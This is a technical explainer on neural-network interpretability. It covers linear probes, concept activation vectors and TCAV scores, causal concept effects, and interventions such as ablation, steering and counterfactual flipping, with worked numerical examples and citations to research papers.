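# Linear probes and concept activation vectors: measuring whether a neural network uses what it encodes

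## What are linear probes and concept activation vectors, and how do they differ?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the numbers that earlier layers produced. This list is called the layer's activation for that input, and it can contain from a few hundred to several million numbers. Training determines what these numbers respond to, and reading them directly reveals very little.

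A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether they predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in activation space that represents a concept such as "striped". Researchers use it to test how the concept affects the network's output. The two tools share most of their mathematics but differ in purpose, and the difference matters because a network can carry information about a property without using it.

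### Linear classifiers and their directions

A linear classifier for a yes-or-no property takes an activation vector *h* and computes *w · h + b* by multiplying each number in *h* by the corresponding weight in *w*, adding up the results and adding a constant *b*. A positive sum means yes and a negative sum means no. The activations for which the sum is zero form the decision boundary, which is a line when *h* has two numbers, a plane when it has three and a hyperplane when it has more.

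The weight vector *w* is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the "yes" side. A step along *w* raises the sum more than an equally long step in any other direction, while a step parallel to the boundary leaves the sum unchanged. In a linear probe, *w* is the probe direction.

For a property with many possible values, the classifier has one row of weights per value. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, wrote such a probe as softmax(*Wh + b*), where softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The boundary between any two values is still perpendicular to the difference between their rows.

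### Training and scoring a probe

The researcher runs labelled inputs through a trained network, records the activations at one layer, and fits *W* and *b* so that the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels. The network's weights stay fixed. The fitting problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on examples held back from its training, because a probe with many inputs can fit its training labels by chance.

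Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 categories, a probe on the raw input got 99% of held-out images wrong. Probe error fell to 94% after the first block of layers, 77% about halfway through and 31% after the last block.

This fall occurs even though no layer can add information about the image, since each works only from what earlier layers pass on. Alain and Bengio explained this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same file in hexadecimal code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognise the lion only from the photograph. Linear probes measure this kind of accessibility. A layer with a low score may still contain the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

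### Building a concept activation vector

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to let an analyst choose a concept after the network was trained, even one that is not among its labels. The analyst collects examples of the concept (some of their experiments used only 30 images from a search engine) and a second set of random images. The analyst then runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples.

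A CAV depends on the comparison set. If the analyst replaces the random images with pictures of dotted and meshed textures, the resulting "relative" CAV captures what distinguishes stripes from those textures and drops whatever all three have in common. The examples also bring in associations that the analyst may not have intended. Kim and colleagues found that the three pictures of stripes most similar to a CAV for "CEO" were pinstripes, which they linked to the suits and ties that a CEO may wear.

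Any two sets of images will produce a CAV, even two random sets. So Kim and colleagues repeated the fit with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts whose TCAV scores were consistent. A TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which a small step along the CAV raises the network's score for that class.

### One classifier, two uses

The same trained classifier can serve as a linear probe and supply a concept activation vector (CAV). In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes at several layers of an image classifier to separate snakes from other images. They used each probe's accuracy on held-out images to measure how well the layer had learned the concept, and used the vector perpendicular to the probe's boundary as the CAV. In *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with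 Linear Probes*, Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) also treat CAVs as one kind of linear probe, alongside ordinary classifier probes and regression concept vectors, which predict a quantity such as the share of blue pixels in an image.

*From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), distinguishes the two methods differently: CAVs use one yes-or-no classifier per concept, while probing uses one classifier with many labels, often grammatical ones. This fairly describes common practice in image and language research, but it is not a mathematical requirement.

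The more useful difference is what the researcher does with the trained classifier. With a probe, the accuracy is the finding and the researcher can discard the weights, whereas with a CAV, the researcher checks the accuracy first and then uses the weights to test the network's output. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats the classifier's accuracy as a measure of whether the network encodes the concept, and the sensitivity of the output to steps along the CAV as a measure of whether the network uses it. Both interpretations need qualification, the first for reasons discussed below.

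Keeping the weights also makes the choice of classifier matter more, because quite different directions can classify almost equally well. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) lists several methods in current use. The original software defaults to a support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide margin on either side, and logistic regression is also common. A third method requires no fitting and uses the mean difference, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it.

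### An example with two numbers

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, and half of all inputs contain the concept. The activations average (1, 1) for inputs with the concept and (−1, −1) for inputs without it. The two numbers vary independently around these averages, each following a bell curve, with variance 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The concept therefore shifts both numbers by the same amount, but the second is noisier.

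The mean difference is (2, 2), which points along (1, 1). The best linear classifier weights each number by its shift divided by its variance, which gives (2/1, 2/4), a vector that points along (4, 1). Each direction turns an activation into a single score, and the sign of that score determines the predicted class.

| Direction | Average score with the concept | Standard deviation | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
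| (4, 1), best classifier | 5 | 4.47 | 87% |
| (1, 1), mean difference | 2 | 2.24 | 81% |
| (1, 0), first number only | 1 | 1 | 84% |

Accuracy depends on how many standard deviations the average score is from zero, which is about 1.12 for the best classifier and 0.89 for the mean difference. Ignoring the activation's second number works better than weighting both numbers equally. The best classifier's direction and the mean difference are 31 degrees apart, although both come from the same data and are reasonable candidates for "the direction of the concept". The probe's training data can't determine which of them, if either, the rest of the network responds to, because that depends on the later layers.

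### High scores without the network's help

A good probe score does not by itself show that the network has learned the property. One reason is that the input already contains the property, and even random layers can make it easier to read. When Alain and Bengio placed probes in a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% through the random layers. Random layers do not help with every property, however. Graziani and colleagues found that linear regression for colour and texture failed badly on an untrained image network but worked well after training, even when the network had been trained on entirely random labels. For the colour cyan, the error was lower after training on random labels (0.032) than after training on the true ones (0.070).

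The probe's own capacity is another obstacle. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures it for probes that predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. The control task randomly gives each distinct word one of 45 tags and repeats that tag wherever the word occurs. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

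On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The difference between the two scores, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more powerful probe was only 0.1 points better on the real task but 21.6 points better at memorising random tags. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes, although the 71.2% score shows that linear probes also memorise a lot.

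Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). On untrained layers above ELMo's word vectors, the probe's accuracy was almost as high (96.3%), but its selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation.

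Control tasks have also drawn objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. The ideal solution is therefore a pure lookup table, which makes the task a poor imitation of language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the premise that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on such tags and so looked unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to be cautious about a high score, but it does not prove that the activations lack the property.

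The method also needs adapting outside single words. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) noted this limitation for properties of whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method for probes that predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning lead to success when transplanted into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that detecting position gives a probe no advantage over its control. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

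### Decodable information and used information

A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. Even if a probe has passed every control, so that its accuracy reflects only the trained network, the network's later layers may not use what the probe found. Belinkov attributes this gap to the probing procedure. The researcher trains the network for one task and the probe for another, and the probe's score is based on the activations, not the network's output.

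Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' activations.

Recent models show the same pattern. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe accuracy of 1.000 at each of the 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. Changes to the activations had their effect around layer 5, which could not be predicted from the probe's accuracy. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by splitting the activations into many smaller features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases.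 Removing equally large sets that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6% of cases, and removing random sets flipped it in 1%. The experimenters could not tell from the probe's weights alone which of its features also mattered to the model, so they had to remove features and watch the output.

### Three meanings of "several probes"

Papers that train more than one probe for a concept may be doing any of three things, and their results support different conclusions.

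The 500 fits of Kim and colleagues are repeated estimates of one direction. They differ only because each uses different random images, so the scatter among them measures sampling error. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a TCAV score can be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. Schnoor and colleagues question the usual practice of dividing the examples among many CAVs, and argue for using them all to fit a single, more stable one.

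A researcher can find successive directions for the same label by training a probe, removing its direction from the activations, and training another on what is left. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats this until new probes fail to predict the label. Each new probe relies on information that the earlier ones left behind, so the number of rounds gives some indication of how widely the property is spread across the activation.

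**One probe for each value or part of a concept.** *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trains three probes on the same sentence representation to recover its subject, verb and object. Similarly, a part-of-speech probe for 45 tags has 45 rows of weights, one for each tag. These directions differ because the labels differ, so having many of them isn't evidence that any single label needs more than one direction.

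## Does a TCAV score measure a causal effect?

Kim and colleagues designed the TCAV score to find out whether a network uses a concept, which a probe's accuracy cannot establish. The score records how the network actually responds to a very small step along the CAV. That response matches the effect of the concept only if the CAV represents that concept and nothing else, and neither the score nor its significance test shows whether it does.

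### From a gradient to a score

Suppose a network classifies photographs and the class of interest is "zebra". The layers after the chosen layer form a function *g*, which takes an activation *h* and computes the score for zebra. Kim and colleagues use the logit, the number the network computes for a class before softmax, as this score.

The gradient of *g* at *h*, written ∇*g*(*h*), lists how fast the class score rises as each number in the activation increases. Its inner product with the CAV *v*, scaled to length 1, is the rate of change along the CAV:

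*S*(*x*) = ∇*g*(*h*(*x*)) · *v* = limit, as ε → 0, of [*g*(*h*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *g*(*h*(*x*))] / ε

This number, *S*(*x*), is the sensitivity of image *x* to the concept. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with *S*(*x*) > 0.

A TCAV score near 1 means that a small step along the CAV raises the zebra score for almost every zebra image, and a TCAV score near 0 means that it does so for almost none. A TCAV score of 0.5 is neutral.

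Kim and colleagues run a two-sided t-test on the scores from their 500 or so repeated fits to check whether they are consistent. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5, and they halve the usual significance threshold to allow for two hypotheses. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a variant that compares the scores with those of CAVs trained with random images in place of concept examples. The test correctly removed "dotted", which had a high score for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

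With 500 runs, however, the test can detect very small differences from 0.5. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. Every run also uses the same concept images, so the test cannot reveal a fault in them.

### An example with five images

Suppose the layer produces only two numbers and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The class contains five images.

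| Image | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.01, 0.005) | 0.01 | yes |
| B | (0.03, −0.01) | 0.01 | yes |
| C | (−0.02, 0.04) | 0.02 | yes |
| D | (3, 4) | 5 | yes |
| E | (−5, −5) | −7 | no |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8, but the average sensitivity is −0.39 because the large negative value for image E outweighs the four positive ones. If the sensitivity of image D fell from 5 to 0.01, the score would still be 0.8, but if all five sensitivities fell by 0.03, the score would drop to 0.2.

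Kim and colleagues noted that the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities and that other summaries could include magnitude. Ignoring magnitude loses the most information at the layer just before the class scores, where the logit is a weighted sum of the activations. The gradient there is the same for every image, so all the sensitivities are equal and the score for a given CAV can only be 0 or 1, however weak the response.

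### Small steps and whole concepts

A derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, but an analyst usually wants to know what would happen if the stripes disappeared. These effects can differ if, for example, the zebra score rises with the amount of stripes up to a limit and then levels off. An image well past that limit has a sensitivity of zero, so it doesn't count as positive, even though removing its stripes would lower the zebra score considerably.

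Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, criticise TCAV for relying on this first-order approximation and point out that a single score cannot separate necessary from sufficient concepts. If "fever" has a high score for a network that diagnoses flu, the analyst still doesn't know whether every patient diagnosed with flu has a fever, or whether every patient with a fever gets that diagnosis. Yeh and colleagues review a variant that addresses the approximation's limitation to small steps. It adds up the gradient along a path from an activation with the concept's component reduced or removed to the original activation. The sum captures the change over the whole path, including the part before the class score levels off.

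However, even a finite step along the CAV changes the activation, not the photograph. There may be no photograph that produces the new activation, and adding stripes to a real photograph may move its activation in a different direction.

### Changing the concept in the image

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept by changing the input. For a concept *C* that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

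CaCE = E[*f* | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f* | do(*C* = 0)]

Here *f* is the classifier's output and E is an average over images. The "do" notation, which comes from causal inference, means setting the concept to a given value in every image while leaving everything else unchanged. Without it, the formula would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't, and these may differ in many other ways.

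The definition assumes that a process generates images from a list of concepts plus random variation, and that one concept can change while the others stay fixed. Goyal and colleagues note that the second assumption fails for concepts that exclude each other. The size of the effect also depends on the process. For example, pasting a car into a photograph of a street may have a different effect from using a photograph of a street that already has one.

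The researchers built datasets in which they controlled the concept, so that they could know its true effect. In one, a classifier predicted whether bars were horizontal or vertical, and the researchers flipped each bar's colour between red and green to see how the prediction changed. In another, they pasted a cut-out object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose these scenes because they are easy to confuse, and a classifier that could easily tell the scenes apart learned to ignore the object.

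| Images and concept | Share with the concept in each class | CaCE | Same difference without "do" | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, red | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars, red | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars, red | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
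| Rooms, pasted object | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

TCAV failed most clearly on a set of bars in which 90% of the horizontal ones and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The network learned to ignore colour, so the causal concept effect was zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. The score was lower, at 0.96, for the network trained on the 98% and 2% split, which did use colour.

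Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV tends to overestimate a concept's importance. The size of the overestimate can't be found by subtracting one measure from the other, because they have different scales. CaCE is a difference in predicted probability and is neutral at 0, whereas TCAV is a share of images and is neutral at 0.5. A TCAV score of 0.99 and a CaCE of 0.60 therefore don't imply an error of 0.39. In the room experiment, both measures rank the four networks in the same order. The bars experiment is stronger evidence of overestimation, because TCAV gives a score of 1.0 where the effect is zero, and the difference in scale can't explain that.

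Outside such controlled datasets, the causal concept effect is hard to measure. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. The estimates for the bars were within 0.05 of the true effect when the model's decoder generated both images in each pair, but when the model altered existing images, the estimate was 0.04 for a true effect of 0.39. The generative model can also learn the correlations it is supposed to remove and, for example, add cars whenever it adds bicycles. For text, people can edit the examples by hand, as they did for CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews.

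### Which part of TCAV is correlational?

An analyst uses correlations in the data to find the CAV, but once that direction is fixed, the gradient follows from the network's own weights. It gives the change in the class score for a small change in the activation along the CAV, whatever correlations the data contained. Kim and colleagues accordingly classed TCAV among the methods that perturb a network and observe the result. Goyal and colleagues describe TCAV as relying purely on correlations, and Yeh and colleagues write that it captures only an associative relationship, but these descriptions fit only the step of finding the CAV.

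A simplified version of the bars shows how both descriptions can be right. Suppose the activation has two numbers. The first is +1 for vertical and −1 for horizontal, and the second is +1 for green and −1 for red. The class score for "vertical" is twice the first number, so colour has no effect on it. Half of the bars are vertical, 90% of the vertical bars are green, and 90% of the horizontal bars are red.

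The average activation is (0.8, 1) for green bars and (−0.8, −1) for red ones. If the analyst uses the difference between these means as the CAV for "green", the CAV is (1.6, 2). The gradient of the class score is (2, 0) everywhere, so its inner product with the unit-length CAV is 1.25 for every input. Because this is always positive, the TCAV score is 1.0, even though repainting a bar would not change the class score.

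The sensitivity of 1.25 is correct, because a small step along this CAV raises the network's score for "vertical". But the step also moves the activation towards "vertical", and that movement accounts for the whole response. The mistake is to label the CAV "green". Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class probably made TCAV give a misleading result in their experiment, and this is one way that could have happened.

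Well-chosen concept examples can prevent the problem. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the captions were wrong. Each network could rely on the picture, the caption or both. To isolate the caption concept, they made examples that kept the caption and shuffled all the other pixels. They then measured each network's accuracy on images without captions. For cucumbers, this accuracy rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture concept. The experiment is small, and accuracy without captions only approximates what each network used, but the result shows that the score can track how much a network relies on a concept when the examples isolate that concept.

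### Averaging over many CAVs

Apart from the question of what a CAV represents, its direction depends on the random images in the comparison set. Multi-TCAV, the usual remedy, divides *R* random images into *s* separate sets, fits one CAV to each, and averages the scores:

*T*multi = (*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₛ) / *s*

Wenkmann and Garreau analysed what this achieves. They kept the concept examples fixed and let the number of random examples per CAV, *N*, grow. For logistic regression, they proved that the CAV β*ᴺ* settles on a limiting vector β∞, with errors that follow a bell curve:

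√*N* (β*ᴺ* − β∞) → Normal(0, Σ)

The CAV's variance therefore falls as 1/*N*. So does the variance of any one image's sensitivity, since that sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries. The variance of the TCAV score need not fall this way. If an image's sensitivity to the limiting CAV is zero, any CAV trained on finite data gives it a small positive or negative sensitivity, more or less by chance. More data make this value smaller but do not settle its sign. Averaging over many such images does not remove this randomness, because the same CAV determines all their signs.

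To test the theory, Wenkmann and Garreau varied *N* from 10 to 300, fitted 50 CAVs at each value, and repeated the procedure ten times. They used image classifiers, a network that predicts income from census data, two language models and two models that combine images with text. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as 1/*N* throughout, but the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same in most settings. Averaging the score over *s* runs reduced its variance in proportion to 1/*s*.

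They therefore recommend that an analyst who needs a stable direction use the mean difference and put as many random examples as possible into one CAV. For a stable score, they recommend averaging over many runs of modest size.

### Replacing the sign with a smooth score

Schnoor and colleagues trace the instability to TCAV's use of only the sign of each image's sensitivity, *S*. In ordinary TCAV, an image contributes 1 if *S* is positive and 0 otherwise. In their method, α-TCAV, it contributes Φ(α*S*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. A very large α reproduces the ordinary TCAV score, and an α close to zero gives every image a score close to 0.5.

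The analysis models the sensitivity of one image as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²/*N*, where *N* is the total number of examples. The chance of a positive sign is then Φ(√*N* μ/σ). For a neutral image (μ = 0), this chance is 0.5 at every sample size, so the variance is 0.25, the largest possible for a score between 0 and 1. A weak effect can produce nearly the same variance in practice. With μ/σ = 0.01, the variance is still 0.245 at *N* = 300, although it falls to zero as *N* grows.

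Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of α:

- α* = √(*N*/(*s* − 1)) / σ gives the same average score as Multi-TCAV with *s* sets, but from a single CAV and with no larger variance. For a neutral image, the variance is lower by a third when *s* = 2 and by about 36% when *s* is large.
- α† = √*N* / σ turns the score into the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive, given the data and no prior preference for any value of μ.

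The table below applies their formulas to 400 examples, which Multi-TCAV divides into four sets of 100. The "positive" image has μ/σ = 0.1.

| Method | Neutral image: mean | Neutral image: variance | Positive image: mean | Positive image: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CAV, sign only | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.98 | 0.022 |
| Multi-TCAV, four CAVs | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.84 | 0.033 |
| One CAV, α* | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.84 | 0.017 |
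| One CAV, α† | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.92 | 0.017 |

Averaging over four CAVs helps a great deal with the neutral image, but it makes the result worse for the positive image. The average score moves towards 0.5 and the variance rises from 0.022 to 0.033, because each CAV is trained on only a quarter of the data. This is why Schnoor and colleagues object to dividing the examples, while Wenkmann and Garreau, who focus on near-neutral images, recommend it.

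To score a whole class, Schnoor and colleagues first divide each image's sensitivity by its own standard deviation across repeated CAVs. This makes the score a better guide to statistical confidence, but the score still doesn't measure the size of the effect. Making a gradient a thousand times longer multiplies both the sensitivity and its standard deviation by a thousand, so their ratio stays the same. Suppose the two numbers in the five-image example's CAV vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. With α† set separately for each image, image A contributes 0.96 and image D contributes 0.98, although their sensitivities are 0.01 and 5. The class score is 0.70 instead of 0.8.

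### Sampling noise and a direction that is wrong on average

Averaging and smoothing both reduce the scatter around the limiting CAV, but they do not change the limit. In the example with coloured bars, a small sample might give a mean difference of (1.4, 2) or (1.8, 2), and the average over many samples approaches (1.6, 2), a direction that still mixes colour with orientation. The choice of classifier can also introduce a systematic error that more runs would not remove.

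Schnoor and colleagues observed this kind of error in an experiment on bird photographs. They used three network seeds, ten attributes, ten classes and up to 400 examples per CAV, and drew each CAV 250 times. For every method, the variance of the class score fell as the number of examples increased. The variance was lowest for α* and highest for the ordinary TCAV score. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts.

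They judged the scores against two reference directions. The first is the mean difference between all birds with an attribute and all birds without it. Some species have the attribute more often than others, so this direction can partly reflect species. The second is the difference within each species, averaged over species. The two references often gave different values for the share of a class's images with positive sensitivity. For some of the smoothed scores, the error relative to the second reference rose slightly as the number of examples grew, because the shrinking noise exposed the systematic difference between the two directions.

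The same correction works for the coloured bars. The mean difference between green and red is (0, 2) among both vertical and horizontal bars. Averaging these differences gives a CAV that contains only colour, and the sensitivity is zero for every bar. The ordinary TCAV score would then be 0, which looks like a strong negative influence, whereas α-TCAV assigns 0.5. But to make the correction, the analyst has to know that orientation is the confounder and have a label for it in every example.

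## How is the causal effect of a direction measured by intervention?

The sensitivities behind a TCAV score describe the effect of an infinitely small change in the activation. To measure the effect of a larger change, a researcher alters the activation at one layer and runs the later layers on the result. The effect of the intervention is the difference between the new output and the original one. As with the coloured bars, this difference is the effect of the concept only if the direction represents that concept alone.

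### Five interventions along one direction

Let *v* be a direction of length 1. The inner product *c* = *v* · *h* is the component of the activation *h* along *v*. An intervention on a single direction replaces *c* with a new value *c*′ and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged:

*h*′ = *h* + (*c*′ − *c*)*v*

The common interventions differ only in the new value:

- Ablation to zero sets *c*′ = 0, so that *h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*. It tests how the network behaves without the component.
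- Ablation to the mean sets *c*′ = *v* · μ, where μ is the average activation over a dataset. It has the same purpose, but avoids a problem with zero. If the component is close to 10 for every input, zero is not neutral but a value that the later layers have never received.
- Steering sets *c*′ = *c* + α, so that *h*′ = *h* + α*v*. It tests whether more of the component produces more of some behaviour.
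- Interchange sets *c*′ = *v* · *h*ₛ, where *h*ₛ is the activation for a second input, called the source. It tests whether the component carries the information that distinguishes the two inputs.
- Counterfactual flipping moves the activation to the other side of a probe's decision boundary, to test whether the network then behaves as if the property had the opposite value. For a boundary through the origin, *c*′ = −α|*c*| puts the activation on the "no" side and *c*′ = α|*c*| puts it on the "yes" side.

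The last of these is the one-direction case of AlterRep, which Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement Prediction*. The full method takes several directions *w*₁, *w*₂, … from INLP, removes them all from the activation, and adds each one back with the chosen sign:

*h*′ = *P*(*h*) ± α(|*w*₁ · *h*|*w*₁ + |*w*₂ · *h*|*w*₂ + …)

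Here *P*(*h*) is the activation without these directions. Ravfogel and colleagues used the method on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. When they changed whether BERT's activations marked a word as inside a relative clause, its predictions of singular or plural verbs shifted as expected from English grammar.

For example, the activation might be (3, 1), the direction (1, 1)/√2, and the output the activation's first number. The activation's component along the direction is then 4/√2, or about 2.83, which corresponds to the vector (2, 2).

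| Intervention | New component | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | (3, 1) | 3 |
| Ablation to zero | 0 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Ablation to the mean, with mean (0, 2) | 1.41 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Steering, adding (1, 1) | 4.24 | (4, 2) | 4 |
| Interchange, with source (−2, 0) | −1.41 | (0, −2) | 0 |
| Flipping, with α = 1 | −2.83 | (−1, −3) | −1 |

The source's own output is −2, but the interchange gives 0 because the direction carries only part of the difference between the two activations. Ablation has a less obvious flaw in this example, which is that its effect can depend on the second number, even though the output normally ignores it. If the activation were (1, 5), ablation to zero would subtract (3, 3) and change the output from 1 to −2, and most of that change would come from the second number.

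### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour disappears without it. Steering tests whether the component is sufficient, meaning that adding it produces the behaviour. Interchange and flipping can test either. For example, giving a sentence about a man the "female" component of another sentence tests whether that component is sufficient to produce "her", and making the opposite change in a sentence about a woman tests whether it is necessary.

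A component can be sufficient for an output without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose a network answers "yes" if at least one of two components equals 1. When both equal 0, setting either one to 1 produces a "yes", so each is sufficient. When both equal 1, ablating either one does not change the answer, so neither is necessary. If the network instead requires both components to equal 1, ablating either one removes the "yes", but adding only one to an activation that has neither does not produce it.

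An ablation that has no effect does not prove that the network ignores the direction, because another direction may carry the same information or later layers may compensate for the loss. Even when steering changes the output as intended, the change may have little to do with how the network normally works, because a large enough steering coefficient α can produce activations that no real input would produce.

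### Random directions, matched variance and side effects

Almost any large change to an activation will change the output, so a researcher needs to know how much of the effect is specific to the chosen direction. The simplest control is to repeat the intervention with many random directions and check whether the chosen one has a larger effect than nearly all of them.

Random directions are a weak baseline, however. In a layer with 1,000 numbers, the squared cosine between a random direction and any given direction averages 1/1,000, so a random direction overlaps little with whatever affects the later layers. It also usually has less variance than a probe direction. Ablation to the mean replaces an activation's component along a direction with the average component, so the mean squared change equals the variance along that direction. If the layer's total variance is 1,000, a random direction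 has a variance of 1 on average. A probe direction might have a variance of 50. Ablating it would then remove 50 times as much variance, and its larger effect on the output could simply reflect that larger change.

A matched-variance control avoids this by using random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe direction. Tiwari and colleagues applied a related idea when they removed sets of features important to the model and equally large sets chosen at random. For steering, the control step should have the same length as the step along the probe direction and, ideally, the same size relative to the natural variation along its own direction.

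Neither control shows what else the intervention changed. Intervening on a direction might affect grammatical number and also damage the network's knowledge of geography. Researchers can test for such side effects by measuring accuracy on unrelated tasks, the change in predictions on ordinary text, or the quality of the model's writing. Side effects also depend on the method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that projecting out the mean difference, or using the erasure method LEACE, removes information in a more targeted way than INLP.

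### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both the intended change and the side effects in the activation. They train one set of probes to carry out the intervention. To check the result, they train a separate set, the validation probes, to predict the target property and another property that should stay the same.

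Completeness measures how fully the intervention changed the target property. The definition uses the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Let *P*′ be the validation probe's prediction after the intervention. For a flip to a chosen value, the goal is a probability of 1 for that value. For a removal, the goal is the uniform distribution *U*, which gives each of the *k* possible values the same probability:

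Completeness of a flip = 1 − TV(*P*′, goal)

Completeness of a removal = 1 − (*k*/(*k* − 1)) TV(*P*′, *U*)

Selectivity measures how little the other property changed. If *Q* is the validation probe's prediction for that property before the intervention and *Q*′ its prediction afterwards, then

Selectivity = 1 − TV(*Q*′, *Q*)/*m*

where *m* is the larger of 1 − min(*Q*) and max(*Q*), and keeps the result between 0 and 1. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measured with control tasks.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*), where *C* is completeness and *S* is selectivity. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a low reliability.

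Suppose an intervention tries to change a subject from singular to plural, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, so the completeness is 0.8. If the intervention had instead aimed to remove the property, the same prediction would give a completeness of only 0.4, because the probe still assigns one value a much higher probability than the other. If the prediction for another noun moves from 90% singular to 70% singular, the distance is 0.2, *m* is 0.9 and the selectivity is 0.78. The reliability of the change from singular to plural is then 0.79.

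The experiments used sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", in which the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, and the property to preserve was the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb. Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on sentences in which the two properties were independent. They trained the interventions on data that kept the natural correlations between them, since a researcher often cannot remove these in practice.

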